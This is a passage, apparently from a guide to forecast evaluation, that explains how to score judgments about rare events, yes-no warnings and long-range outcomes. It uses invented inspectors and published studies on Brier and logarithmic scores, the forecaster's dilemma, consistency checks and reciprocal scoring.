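The table gives approximate detection delays for the over-extremity chart when it uses all 400 judgments a year and allows one false alarm in ten years. The last column covers a drift in which the share of her 80% forecasts that come true falls by half a percentage point a month.

| Conditions | Sudden fall to 75% | Sudden fall to 70% | Half a point a month |
|---|---|---|---|
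| Independent outcomes, known at once | 11 months | 4 months | 12 months |
| Ten linked outcomes per site | 16 months | 7 months | 15 months |
| Linked outcomes, known after two months | 18 months | 9 months | 17 months |

In the last row, the slow drift has reached more than eight points by the time the chart detects it. Her Year 3 slope of 0.69 implies a similar error, with events she put at 80% happening about 72% of the time.

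Agnes can detect a drift sooner by accepting more false alarms. If outcomes are independent and she learns them at once, allowing a false alarm every two years instead of every ten lets her detect a fall to 75% in about 5 months instead of 11. A false alarm might take her an afternoon of checking whether the AI, the permit office or her own habits have changed. For most of her decisions, finding a real drift sooner seems worth that time.

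## How can judgments about rare events be scored?

Ordinary scoring rules work for rare events, but a person's log seldom contains enough such events to show whether the probabilities were right. Using the logarithmic score usually detects a probability that is too low sooner than using the Brier score, and counting the events is faster than either. When the true chance is around one in ten thousand, a career of judgments usually isn't enough to reveal even a tenfold error.

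### What a tenfold error costs

Marek, an invented colleague of Agnes, does 400 scaffolding inspections a year. At each one, he gives the probability that part of the scaffold will fail before the next inspection. He always says 0.1%, but the true chance is 1%.

The error adds (0.01 − 0.001)², or 0.00008, to his expected Brier penalty. That is less than a hundredth of what Agnes's over-extremity added to hers. It adds 0.014 to his expected logarithmic penalty. Both amounts are small next to the effect of a single failure, as his average scores for a year show:

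| Failures in 400 inspections | Brier, if he says 0.1% | Brier, if he says 1% | Logarithmic, if he says 0.1% | Logarithmic, if he says 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.00010 | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.00250 | 0.00255 | 0.018 | 0.022 |
| 2 | 0.00499 | 0.00500 | 0.036 | 0.033 |
| 3 | 0.00749 | 0.00745 | 0.053 | 0.045 |

The first failure multiplies his Brier average by about 2,500 and his logarithmic average by about 18. But someone who says 1% would have similar averages after one failure, so a high score mostly shows that something failed. If the true chance is 1%, the 1% forecast is more accurate, but it gets the better logarithmic score only after two failures and the better Brier score only after three. The year would bring fewer than two failures 9% of the time and fewer than three 24% of the time.

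The next table shows how many inspections Marek would need for an 80% chance of detecting his error, with the usual 5% limit on false alarms, if failures are independent.

| Method | Brier | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| Compare his average with the score an accurate forecaster would expect | 11 million | 11,000 |
| Compare his score with that of a rule that says 1% at the same inspections | 2,900 | 1,400 |
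| Count the failures | 430 | 430 |

Counting failures works best because it tests only whether 0.1% is believable. Three failures in 430 inspections would be enough to doubt that figure, since a calibrated person would see that many only about 1% of the time. Marek should therefore keep scoring his log but test his smallest probabilities by comparing the number of failures with the sum of the probabilities he stated.

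*Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* favors the logarithmic score for decisions about unlikely events with serious consequences, such as drought in the United Kingdom. Its advantage over the Brier score is modest. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* compares a correct forecast of 0.1% with one of 0.033%. Even with 10,000 cases, the Brier score fails to separate the two 79% of the time and the logarithmic score 70% of the time.

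### Judging people only on the disasters

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) explain in *Forecaster's Dilemma* why asking who saw a collapse coming is a bad way to choose whom to trust. If an evaluation covers only the disasters that happened, a forecaster who always predicts disaster will do well.

In a simulation of 10,000 outcomes, only a third of the variation was predictable. One forecaster knew everything that could be known in advance. A second had the same knowledge but always added a large amount to the forecast. Over all outcomes, the first had an average squared error of 0.67 and the second 6.96. On the highest 5% of outcomes, the second had the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12.

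If Marek believes a failure has probability q and states p, his expected Brier penalty is normally q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². An evaluation that covers only failures removes the second term, which penalizes false alarms. His expected penalty is then lowest when he states 100%, whatever he believes, so the score is no longer proper. Giving failures extra weight has the same effect to a lesser degree. If his manager counted failures ten times as heavily as safe inspections, Marek would get his best expected score by stating 9% when he believed 1%.

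Selecting cases by their outcome also makes good forecasters look bad. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday and asks whether anyone predicted the demand. On the days with the highest demand, even a calibrated forecast will usually be too low.

An earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009. In 2012 a court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter, though an appeals court later acquitted the scientists. In the days before the earthquake, seismologists had put the chance of a large one nearby at roughly one in a thousand. The earthquake is some evidence that this estimate was too low, but judging it properly would require knowing what happened on all the other occasions when they gave a similar estimate.

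Researchers can make the same mistake. Lerch and colleagues compared four models of the American economy using quarterly data from 1985 to 2011. When they kept only the quarters with the highest inflation, about a tenth of the total, all four models seemed to predict inflation better four quarters ahead than for the current quarter. Loveday and Hertneky (2025) point out in *Evaluating extreme precipitation forecasts* that some evaluations of AI weather models still have this problem.

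Selecting cases by the forecast is safe. Marek's manager can examine every inspection where Marek put the risk of collapse at 5% or more, because that group includes the scaffolds that stayed up.

### Giving more weight to extremes without losing honesty

A firm may still care more about errors on dangerous days. If it forecasts a quantity, such as wind speed, it can use a threshold-weighted score. This is a version of the continuous ranked probability score, which Agnes can use for dates, that gives more weight to the Brier penalties at dangerous levels or counts only those. The weights depend on the level and not on what happened, so every day stays in the score and honest forecasts still do best.

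Suppose Marek forecasts the strongest gust at a crane each day, and the only thresholds that matter are 70 and 80 km/h. He correctly gives a 5% chance of exceeding the first and a 1% chance of exceeding the second. An alarmist says 80% and 60% every day. The table shows the sum of the two Brier penalties.

| Average penalty | Marek | Alarmist |
|---|---|---|
| Only days with a gust above 70 km/h | 1.10 | 0.36 |
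| All days | 0.06 | 0.97 |

The Australian Bureau of Meteorology used a score of this kind to test whether its meteorologists improved automated temperature forecasts in extreme heat. They had largely stopped editing these forecasts, but believed that their edits still helped in such conditions. *The Jive Verification System and its Transformative Impact on Weather Forecasting Operations* (Loveday, Griffiths and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for the summer of 2019–2020. The ordinary squared error showed no such benefit, but a version that counted only temperatures above each station's 97th percentile showed that the meteorologists were clearly better one to three days ahead. They had seen the automated forecasts first, so this is evidence about aided judgment. It suggests that they could still recognise at least some of the occasions when the automated forecasts needed correcting.

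For yes-no events, the logarithmic score already gives extra weight to decisions that depend on a small probability, such as closing a scaffold when its chance of failure exceeds 0.5%.

Weighting adds no data, however, and in simulations by Lerch and colleagues, weighted scores were often no better than ordinary ones at identifying the better forecast. Weighted scores can also mislead when nothing extreme happens. If no gust passes 80 km/h all year, a score that counts only higher speeds will be best for whoever gave those speeds the lowest probability. Marek's firm should use a weighted score alongside the ordinary one, and choose the weights before it sees the outcomes.

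### Scoring yes-or-no warnings

Many judgments about rare events take the form of warnings, without a probability. The classic example is the set of tornado forecasts that Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published in 1884. Finley had divided the central and eastern United States into 18 districts and stated, usually twice a day, whether conditions in each favoured tornadoes. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, gives the results for March to May:

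| | Tornado | No tornado |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 hits | 72 false alarms |
| No tornado forecast | 23 misses | 2,680 correct |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 96.6% of the time, but G. K. Gilbert pointed out that someone who never forecast a tornado would have been right 98.2% of the time. Accuracy is a poor measure here because most of the score comes from the 2,680 cases in which Finley correctly forecast no tornado.

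Other measures tell us more:

- The detection rate is the share of tornadoes that Finley forecast, 28 of 51, or 55%.
- The false-alarm ratio is the share of tornado forecasts that were wrong, 72 of 100, or 72%.
- The critical success index is the number of hits divided by all hits, misses and false alarms, 28/123, or 0.23. Gilbert introduced it in 1884, along with a version that subtracts the hits expected by chance, which gives 0.22.
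- The philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed subtracting the share of tornado-free cases with a false alarm from the detection rate. That gives 0.549 − 0.026, or 0.52.

Never forecasting a tornado scores zero on both Peirce's measure and the critical success index, so both correctly rank Finley's forecasts above it. But issuing more warnings can raise one score and lower the other. If Finley had issued 210 more warnings and caught ten more tornadoes, Peirce's measure would have risen to 0.65, while the critical success index would have fallen to 0.12. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a guide from an Australian research centre, explains that Peirce's measure approaches the detection rate when events are rare. False alarms then barely lower the score.

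Which set of warnings is better depends on how the cost of a warning compares with the loss each hit prevents. Finley's original warnings are worth issuing if that loss is more than 3.6 times the cost of a warning, but the 210 extra warnings are worth issuing only if it is more than 21 times the cost.

Warnings also make drift harder to interpret. If Marek starts closing scaffolds at a 2% chance instead of 5%, his hits and false alarms will both rise even if his judgment is unchanged. He should log the probability as well as the warning, so his firm can tell a change in caution from a change in judgment.

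### Rapidly strengthening hurricanes

The National Hurricane Center faces Finley's problem today when it forecasts rapid intensification, which is an increase of at least 30 knots (56 km/h) in a storm's strongest winds in 24 hours. Cangialosi and colleagues count 23 such episodes in the Atlantic in 2025, about 10% of all forecasts. A forecaster who never predicted one would therefore have been right about 90% of the time.

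The center reports detection rates and the critical success index instead. In both the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific, its official forecasts for storms that intensified rapidly from 2023 to 2025 did better on these measures than the models available to forecasters in real time. The forecasters had seen much of the models' output, so this is encouraging evidence that people add something in difficult cases.

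But the comparison includes only storms that did intensify rapidly at some point, so the forecaster's dilemma applies again. False alarms for storms that never intensified rapidly don't count, which favours whoever predicts rapid intensification more readily. The center also compares wind-speed errors in cases where rapid intensification was either occurring or forecast, which is fairer because it includes false alarms. Here the official Atlantic forecasts had smaller errors than the models at nearly every horizon, while in the eastern Pacific some models did better at longer horizons. The samples are small, and because the Atlantic had only five hurricanes in 2025, many of the 23 episodes probably came from the same few storms.

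### Substitutes for waiting

**Pooling people and events.** Ten inspectors would together make 4,000 judgments a year. As with Agnes's colleagues, the pooled count can be used to judge Marek's calibration only if the others make similar errors. Combining different kinds of event, such as trench collapses and crane accidents, requires a similar assumption.

Pooling is even riskier for estimates of losses in euros. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, finds that experts make so many huge errors when estimating quantities that the average error may never stabilize, however many forecasts one collects. Brier scores avoid this problem because no single penalty can exceed 1.

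**Scoring precursors and near misses.** Marek could forecast a more common problem that often precedes a failure, such as a missing tie between the scaffold and the wall. Suppose he expects to find one at 5% of inspections and thinks 2% of those scaffolds will fail, which together give his 0.1% forecast of failure. He can test the 5% fairly well against a year's log, but not the 2%. If 20% of those scaffolds actually fail, the chance of failure is 1%, ten times his forecast, and he would miss the error because his forecasts of missing ties score so well. He also needs a fixed definition of a near miss, or better reporting will look like growing danger.

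The Forecasting Research Institute does something similar with risks to humanity's survival. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* explains that most forecasts of such catastrophes by 2030 were very low, so the institute will also track milder events, such as international public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths. Both experts and people with strong forecasting records expected about two of these by 2030. The results will show who understands serious epidemics, but using them to judge forecasts of human extinction assumes that both require the same skill.

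**Comparing with a base rate.** If three of 1,500 similar scaffolds failed in the past, the base rate is 0.2%, and Marek should be able to explain why his average forecast is half that. This comparison tests whether his probabilities are too low overall, but not whether he can tell safe scaffolds from dangerous ones. It also assumes that his scaffolds resemble the earlier ones. With only three failures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.04% to 0.6%.

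Seismologists have ranked earthquake forecasts with a gambling score, which divides a shared pot among the forecasters. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* shows that such a score can reward false confidence when it compares forecasts through a reference model. If the true chance of an earthquake is 0.1% and the reference model's forecast is 0.4%, a forecaster gets the best expected score by forecasting 0%. Subtracting the reference model's Brier or logarithmic score from the forecaster's avoids this problem.

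### Claims that no feasible log can test

The table shows how long Marek would need to detect various errors by counting failures, at 400 inspections a year.

| He states | True chance | Inspections needed | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 1,100 | 3 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 430 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 11,000 | 28 |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 4,300 | 11 |
| 0.001% | 0.01% | 43,000 | 107 |

If N independent cases pass without a failure, we can rule out with 95% confidence only failure chances above about 3/N. For example, ten years with 4,000 such cases and no failures would show that the average chance of failure was probably below 0.075%. That record could not support an estimate of one in 100,000, or show that AI advice had improved such an estimate.

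Forecasts of an event that can happen only once are even harder to score. Suppose one person gives the event a chance of one in 10,000 and another gives it one in 100,000. If it happens, the outcome favours the first forecast by ten to one, but if it doesn't, as both people expect, the outcome hardly distinguishes the two. More elaborate scores don't remove this limit. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) warns that forecasts with similar expected scores can still differ greatly in the probabilities they give to the most extreme outcomes.

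For such events, the firm has to examine the reasons behind the number, such as load tests and the ways a scaffold can fail. The log can still show changes in Marek's stated probabilities, because detecting them doesn't require any outcomes. If his unaided probabilities fall from 1% to 0.1% in the year after the firm starts using an AI system, while he keeps finding the same defects, his manager can, without waiting for a collapse, ask him why.

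## What can be scored when the outcome is years away?

Nobody can score a ten-year forecast until the ten years are up. In the meantime, Agnes can score her forecasts of nearer events, check whether her probabilities fit together, study how she revises them, or compare herself with other forecasters. Only the first method compares her forecasts with what happens. The others can expose some kinds of poor judgment, but she could do well on all of them and still be badly wrong.

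Suppose Agnes's firm is thinking of buying land along a planned tram line, and in 2026 she gives the line a 32% chance of opening by the end of 2036. The result will be evidence about Agnes and her AI as they were in 2026, and both will have changed by 2036. Drift takes even longer to detect, because she can't compare her ten-year forecasts from 2026 with those from 2031 until 2041.

Researchers face the same delay. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* notes that the ideal experiments would take at least ten years to produce any findings. Old forecasts are a poor substitute because many are too vague to judge. Open Philanthropy also warns that even a precise forecast may be hard to check if the agency that measured the variable has stopped doing so. Agnes should therefore name a second source for settling each long-range question.

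### Why early results mislead

Suppose Agnes gives each of 100 events a 30% chance of happening within ten years. She is perfectly calibrated, and three of the events happen each year. After three years, nine have happened and the other 91 are still open, because an event can't be recorded as not having happened until the ten years are up.

If she scores only the settled questions, she finds that all nine events happened, though she had given each a 30% chance. Her Brier score on them is 0.49, but it will be 0.21 once all 100 are settled. A colleague who said 90% every time would score 0.01 so far and 0.57 in the end. The bias is reversed for questions like "will this supplier still be in business in 2036?", which can settle early only if the supplier fails.

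The remedy is to ask how likely each event is to happen by several fixed dates. If Agnes also says that each event has a 9% chance of happening within three years, she can score all 100 judgments then, including the 91 where nothing happened.

Early settlement also gives people a reason to misreport. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, studied forecasters who receive their reward as soon as the event occurs and who prefer early rewards to late ones. In their simplest case, the event can happen early or late, and the best report under the Brier score is:

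(q + er) / (1 + er)

Here q is the forecaster's real probability, e is the chance that the event happens early, and r is the extra value of an early reward. If Agnes believes the event has a 30% chance of happening, including a 20% chance of happening early, and values an early reward 50% more than a late one, she maximises her expected reward by reporting 36%. The Brier score is no longer proper for her, because she gives more weight to early rewards and only a "yes" outcome can be settled early. Hoga and Lehmann found strong evidence of this kind of behaviour in data from Metaculus. Giving out all rewards on the same date would remove the distortion, but a reward ten years away gives forecasters little reason to work hard now.

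### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the largest attempt to connect short-range and long-range forecasts on serious risks. Between June and October 2022, 169 people forecast dangers from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, in some cases as far ahead as 2100. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 89 were experts and 80 were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The organisers rewarded both accuracy and explanations that helped others forecast better.

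By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had settled. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

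Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they gave to what happened:

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
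| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four results come from one surprise, so they are weaker evidence of anyone's general skill than results from four unrelated questions would be. The Olympiad question could also settle by 2025 only because AI had succeeded. Otherwise it would still have been open, and nobody would have counted it in the forecasters' favour.

The superforecasters and the experts were similarly accurate overall, but their relative accuracy varied by topic. On climate technology, both groups were too optimistic, though the superforecasters came closer. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50.

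Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned slow trends or unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the rule that extended the trend. Agnes should score a trend rule beside her own long-range judgments, because a rule that assumes no change is too easy to beat where costs or populations are steadily growing.

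The correlations between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about risk by 2100 were all close to zero, so listening to the most accurate participants would do little to settle the disagreement. Short-run skill may still be useful at long range, because accurate and inaccurate forecasters currently believe similar things and nobody yet knows which of them are right. Chance also affects accuracy scores based on 38 questions, which would hide a weak relationship. The questions that settle in 2030 will allow a better test, at a range of about eight years.

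### Does accuracy fall with distance?

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, scored forecasts that people had made in 1988 and 1997 about events up to 25 years ahead. The questions asked which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change. Accuracy fell the further ahead people forecast, and it fell faster for borders than for nuclear weapons. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, even at short range.

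The study was a small addition to a larger project. Tetlock and colleagues list weaknesses including few participants, a crude measure of expertise and little time for people to think. They also rescored the forecasts as if history had gone differently. The specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. The forecasts covered many countries, but those from the same year all depended on the same course of world events.

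Comparisons of scores across time horizons depend heavily on the questions. On open forecasting websites, long-range forecasts can score better than short-range ones because people choose what to ask. If the long-range questions concern rarer events, forecasters will get better Brier scores on them without knowing any more, as rain forecasters do in dry places.

Asking the same question at several horizons helps, but the scores aren't directly comparable because an event is more likely to happen over a longer period. An event with a 5% chance in each five-year period has about a 23% chance over 25 years. A forecaster who knows only these frequencies would have an expected Brier score of about 0.05 at five years and 0.18 at 25. Measuring skill therefore requires a separate baseline at each horizon. Weather services have an easier task because the base rate of rain on a given day is the same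 whether they forecast it one day ahead or three.

Long-range evidence is also scarce for AI forecasters. Good Judgment points out that ForecastBench asks questions up to ten years ahead, but that most of those resolved so far had the shortest horizons.

### Four ways to learn something sooner

| Method | Is it proper? | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Nearer milestones | Yes, for the milestone's probability | Accuracy on nearer events |
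| Consistency checks | No | Whether probabilities fit together |
| Scoring revisions | No | Whether a person updates sensibly |
| Reciprocal scoring | Only for a prediction of other people's forecasts | How well a person predicts a panel |

### Nearer milestones

The tram line needs government funding, and Agnes thinks there is a 60% chance that it will have it by the end of 2028. If it does, she gives the line a 50% chance of opening by 2036, and if it doesn't, 5%. Together these give her overall forecast:

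0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.32

At the end of 2028, she can calculate the Brier score for the 60% forecast. As with Marek's forecasts of missing scaffold ties, that result tests only the first step, not the 50%.

Adding milestones lets her test more of the chain. She could also forecast whether the city will sign a building contract by 2030 if the funding arrives, and score that forecast only if it does. The scoring rule is still proper for this conditional probability, provided that her forecast can't affect the funding. She can't test the last link until the final outcome is known, but records of older tram lines can show whether 50% is plausible.

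A milestone is useful if its result would change her forecast substantially. She expects the funding decision to move her forecast from 32% to either 50% (a 60% chance) or 5% (a 40% chance). The average squared change is 0.6 × 0.18² + 0.4 × 0.27², or 0.049, and her starting uncertainty is 0.32 × 0.68, or 0.218, so the decision should remove about 22% of the uncertainty on average. A public consultation that would move her forecast only to 30% or 34% might be easy to score, but she would learn almost nothing from it about the tram.

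### Do the probabilities fit together?

If Agnes thinks funding has a 60% chance, and opening has a 50% chance if funding comes through, she should give a 30% chance to both happening. Suppose the software prompts her for that number a month later without showing her earlier answers. If nothing has changed and she says 45%, at least one of her numbers is wrong, and we can tell this without waiting until 2036.

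Another check is whether a forecaster's yearly and long-term estimates of the same risk are consistent. If the chance of nuclear war were 1% a year and each year were independent, the chance over a century would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63.4%. Tetlock and colleagues describe two common shortcuts that get this wrong. One is to add the yearly chances, which gives 100%, and the other is to average them, which gives 1%. If Agnes gives a site a 5% chance of flooding each year, that implies about 40% over ten years. If she says 15% for the ten years, she should be able to explain why the risk will fall.

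Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested AI forecasters against ten consistency rules. They measured each violation by the profit a gambler could guarantee by betting against the inconsistent probabilities, and compared the results with Brier scores on questions whose outcomes were known.

The rule that links the chance of two events both happening to a conditional probability, as in the tram example, was the most informative. Its violations had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions based on news articles, so the less consistent models were usually less accurate. The rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100% was much less useful, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36.

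Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that they tested a limited selection of models and that better models may simply be both more consistent and more accurate. Comparing models also doesn't show that a person who becomes more consistent will become more accurate. When the researchers adjusted a model's forecasts to satisfy some of the consistency rules, the forecasts broke those rules less often but were not reliably more accurate.

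A forecaster can always correct inconsistent probabilities in a way that lowers their total Brier penalty, whatever happens. If Agnes gives 60% to an event and 60% to its opposite, her two penalties add up to 0.52 in either case. Changing both to 50% reduces the total to 0.50. But the guaranteed gain is small, and making the correction doesn't help her judge whether the event is likely.

Consistency checks are not proper scoring rules, because any consistent set of forecasts gets a perfect result. Someone who answers 50% to everything passes several of them. Agnes could also ask her AI to make her numbers consistent, so the checks are most informative when she gives each number separately and without help.

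### Scoring the revisions

Agnes will probably revise her tram forecast every few months. If she is calibrated, her current probability should equal the probability she expects, on average, to give next. If she expects to say 40% in June, she should say 40% now. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

It also determines how much her forecasts should move. Foster and Stine (2021), in *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts*, show that the first forecast fixes the expected total movement up to the outcome. For a yes-no event, movement is the sum of the squared revisions, and uncertainty is p(1 − p). For any period before the outcome:

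expected movement = starting uncertainty − expected remaining uncertainty

Suppose Agnes starts another forecast at 30% and then says 50%, 30%, 50% and 30%. Each revision adds 0.04 of movement, for a total of 0.16, but her uncertainty ends where it began, at 0.21. One such sequence could be bad luck, since real news sometimes cancels out. But if her movement clearly exceeds the fall in her uncertainty on average over many events, she is overreacting. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) describes a statistical test based on this difference. One possible cause would be that she changes her forecast whenever a new version of the AI gives a different number.

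People can also revise their forecasts too slowly. *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (Wilkinson and Ferro, 2026) gives the example of a forecaster who moves only halfway from the old forecast to the best current estimate. One upward revision then tends to follow another, so an observer can predict where the forecast is going. The paper's test also covers forecasts of quantities and dates. It can detect a forecaster who always states twice the true uncertainty, which a check of the average forecast would miss.

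Wilkinson and Ferro warn that the test mainly measures whether a person updates coherently. A calibrated series of tram forecasts would probably still pass if it were tested against an unrelated event, because only the last forecast is compared with the outcome. A person who forecasts 30% every year also shows no suspicious movements. The test can therefore provide evidence that someone is miscalibrated, but not that they are calibrated.

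### Predicting another panel

Reciprocal scoring replaces the missing outcome with other people's forecasts. The firm could recruit two panels that don't communicate and ask each member of one to predict the other's median forecast. If Agnes says 35% and the other panel's median is 30%, her penalty is (0.35 − 0.30)², or 0.0025. Karger, Monrad and colleagues argue in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021) that if people expect the others to be skilled and hard-working, their best strategy is to look for the truth.

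One experiment tested this with 1,284 people and ten questions about events in the following weeks, on subjects such as Covid cases and oil prices. One group competed for prizes based on real outcomes, and another for prizes based on closeness to a panel of superforecasters. A control group had no incentive to be accurate.

| What the prize rewarded | Median error, relative to the control group's average |
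|---|---|
| Closeness to the outcome | −0.53 |
| Closeness to the superforecasters | −0.52 |
| Nothing (random draw) | −0.34 |

Scores are in standard deviations, and lower is better. On this main measure, the first two groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the control group. When the researchers scored people's whole range of estimates, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than scoring against outcomes.

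*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that the experiment didn't quite use reciprocal scoring. The participants were predicting a separate expert panel, which wasn't trying to predict them. The experiment therefore shows that a respected panel can stand in for the outcome on short-range questions, but it doesn't show that two panels will find the truth by predicting each other.

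In another study, two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters estimated how 13 policies would affect American deaths from Covid. The teams never communicated, but their rankings of the policies for 2020 had a correlation of 0.83. Yet their combined median forecast of deaths in 2020, made in August, was 280,000, and the actual number was nearly 379,000. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000 deaths, and almost 317,000 people had died by late September. Teams can therefore agree on which policies work best and still greatly underestimate the number of deaths.

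The squared penalty is proper only for a prediction of the other panel's median. If Agnes believes 20% but expects the panel to say 35%, she gets her best expected score by saying 35%. In the Covid study, 7 of the 19 people who completed a survey afterwards admitted that their reports had sometimes differed from their true beliefs, though usually not by much.

Scores that reward agreement can also reward a lazy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who win a prize if they give the same estimate of deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all research the question carefully and say 500 million, or all do nothing and say zero. Either way, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. The researchers suggest recruiting people known to work hard and making them explain their reasoning to teammates. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock,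 recommends using agreement scores to supplement ordinary accuracy scores, which seems the right role for them.

### When both panels use the same AI

The theory behind reciprocal scoring assumes that each forecaster has independent information, so that individual errors tend to cancel out. If everyone consults similar AI models, they share the models' errors.

Suppose the evidence supports a 30% chance that the tram opens. Two panels of twelve people give unaided estimates that average 30%, with a typical spread of 15 points between individuals. Both panels use an AI that estimates 60%, and everyone moves 70% of the way towards that figure. We compare the panels by their averages to keep the arithmetic simple.

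| | Without the AI | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Expected panel average | 30% | 51% |
| Typical chance gap between the panels | 6 points | 2 points |
| Average reciprocal penalty | 0.024 | 0.002 |

The panels agree much more closely and their reciprocal scores improve by about 90%, but both panels' forecasts are now 21 points too high. They would have agreed just as closely if the AI had given 30%, so their agreement doesn't show whether the AI is right.

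Reciprocal scoring gives people a reason to copy the AI. If Agnes thinks the AI is wrong but expects the other panel to follow it, she does best by following it too. Language models have also shown agreement without independent judgment. When they were given the forecasts from prediction markets, GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the market's and matched it exactly on 26 of 122 questions. This account comes from ForecastBench's managers, as quoted by Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the comparison. GPT-4.5's answers may have been good, but they couldn't confirm that the market was right, because the model had already seen the market's forecasts.

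The firm can reduce the problem by collecting everyone's unaided judgments first and comparing the panels on those. It should also give both panels some questions that settle within a year. If the panels' aided judgments grow closer together while their Brier scores on these questions stay the same, the extra agreement probably comes from the AI they share. The firm can't use these scores to detect an AI that is accurate about next year but wrong about 2036.

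## Can the record mislead, and does keeping it improve judgment?

A log of scored judgments can mislead in several ways, most of which are fairly easy to fix. It is less clear whether keeping a log improves judgment. People sometimes become better calibrated after seeing their errors, but some of the improvement seems to come from lowering their confidence on everything, which helps only those who were overconfident.

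### Easy questions and vague ones

In the invented three-year log, Agnes's unaided Brier score rose from 0.160 to 0.190. If she had also logged 100 brick deliveries at 98% in Year 3, and 98 of them had arrived on time, her score would have been 0.156 and she would have seemed to improve. Comparing her with the fixed rule gives some protection, because the rule's score would also improve with the easy deliveries. If the rule gave them 98% too, her skill would stay at about 17%.

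Omissions are harder to catch. If Agnes skips the files she hasn't had time to read, her score may improve while the rule's score hardly changes. The software should therefore create the entries from the firm's schedule, and her yearly report should include the number she left blank.

Even well-run projects have this problem. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) analysed a tournament sponsored by a research agency of the US intelligence services. The agency chose the questions and avoided events with a chance below 10% or above 90%, so nobody could improve their record by answering easy ones. But the average forecaster answered only 65 of the 344 questions. Forecasters working alone who skipped a question received the median score of the others in their group, so it made sense to skip any question on which they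 expected to score worse than the median.

Vague wording makes it hard to decide later whether a forecast came true. Suppose Agnes gives 80% to 20 statements like "the new supplier will cope", and the evidence at the end of the year is mixed. Each statement adds 0.04 to her total penalty if she counts it as true and 0.64 if she counts it as false. Over 400 judgments, counting all 20 as false instead of true raises her Brier score by 0.03, as much as her whole three-year decline. A colleague who can't see her probabilities should settle such cases, and she should also report what her score would be if all of them were counted as true and if all were counted as false.

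In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) found that about 20% of the numerical forecasts in Canadian intelligence reports had no clear outcome, usually because the wording was imprecise. They left these forecasts out of the main analysis, which gave a Brier score of 0.074. When they included them, scoring each outcome as 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 depending on the evidence, the score rose to 0.090. This was a lenient test, since a 75% forecast incurs no penalty if the event "partially" happened and its outcome is scored as 0.75.

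Forecasters who leave out numbers can avoid being scored. At a conference described by the Harvard Kennedy School (2026), the psychologist Philip Tetlock said that "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from 20% to 80%, and that prominent experts have little to gain from being more precise. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, found that accuracy drops substantially when readers rely on their own interpretation of such terms.

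### When a decision hides or changes the outcome

Suppose Agnes estimates the chance that each of 100 subcontractors would finish a job on time, and her firm hires only those she puts at 70% or more. She gives 50 of them an 80% chance, and 40 of those finish on time, so her log looks perfectly calibrated. She gives the other 50 a 40% chance, and the firm rejects them. If 30 of the rejected subcontractors would have finished on time, she was 20 points too pessimistic about them, but the log can't show this because they never did the job.

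Hidden outcomes also let her protect her score. If she thinks a subcontractor has a 50% chance of success and says so, she can expect a Brier penalty of 0.25 if the firm hires it. If she says 30% instead, the firm won't hire it and the forecast will never be scored.

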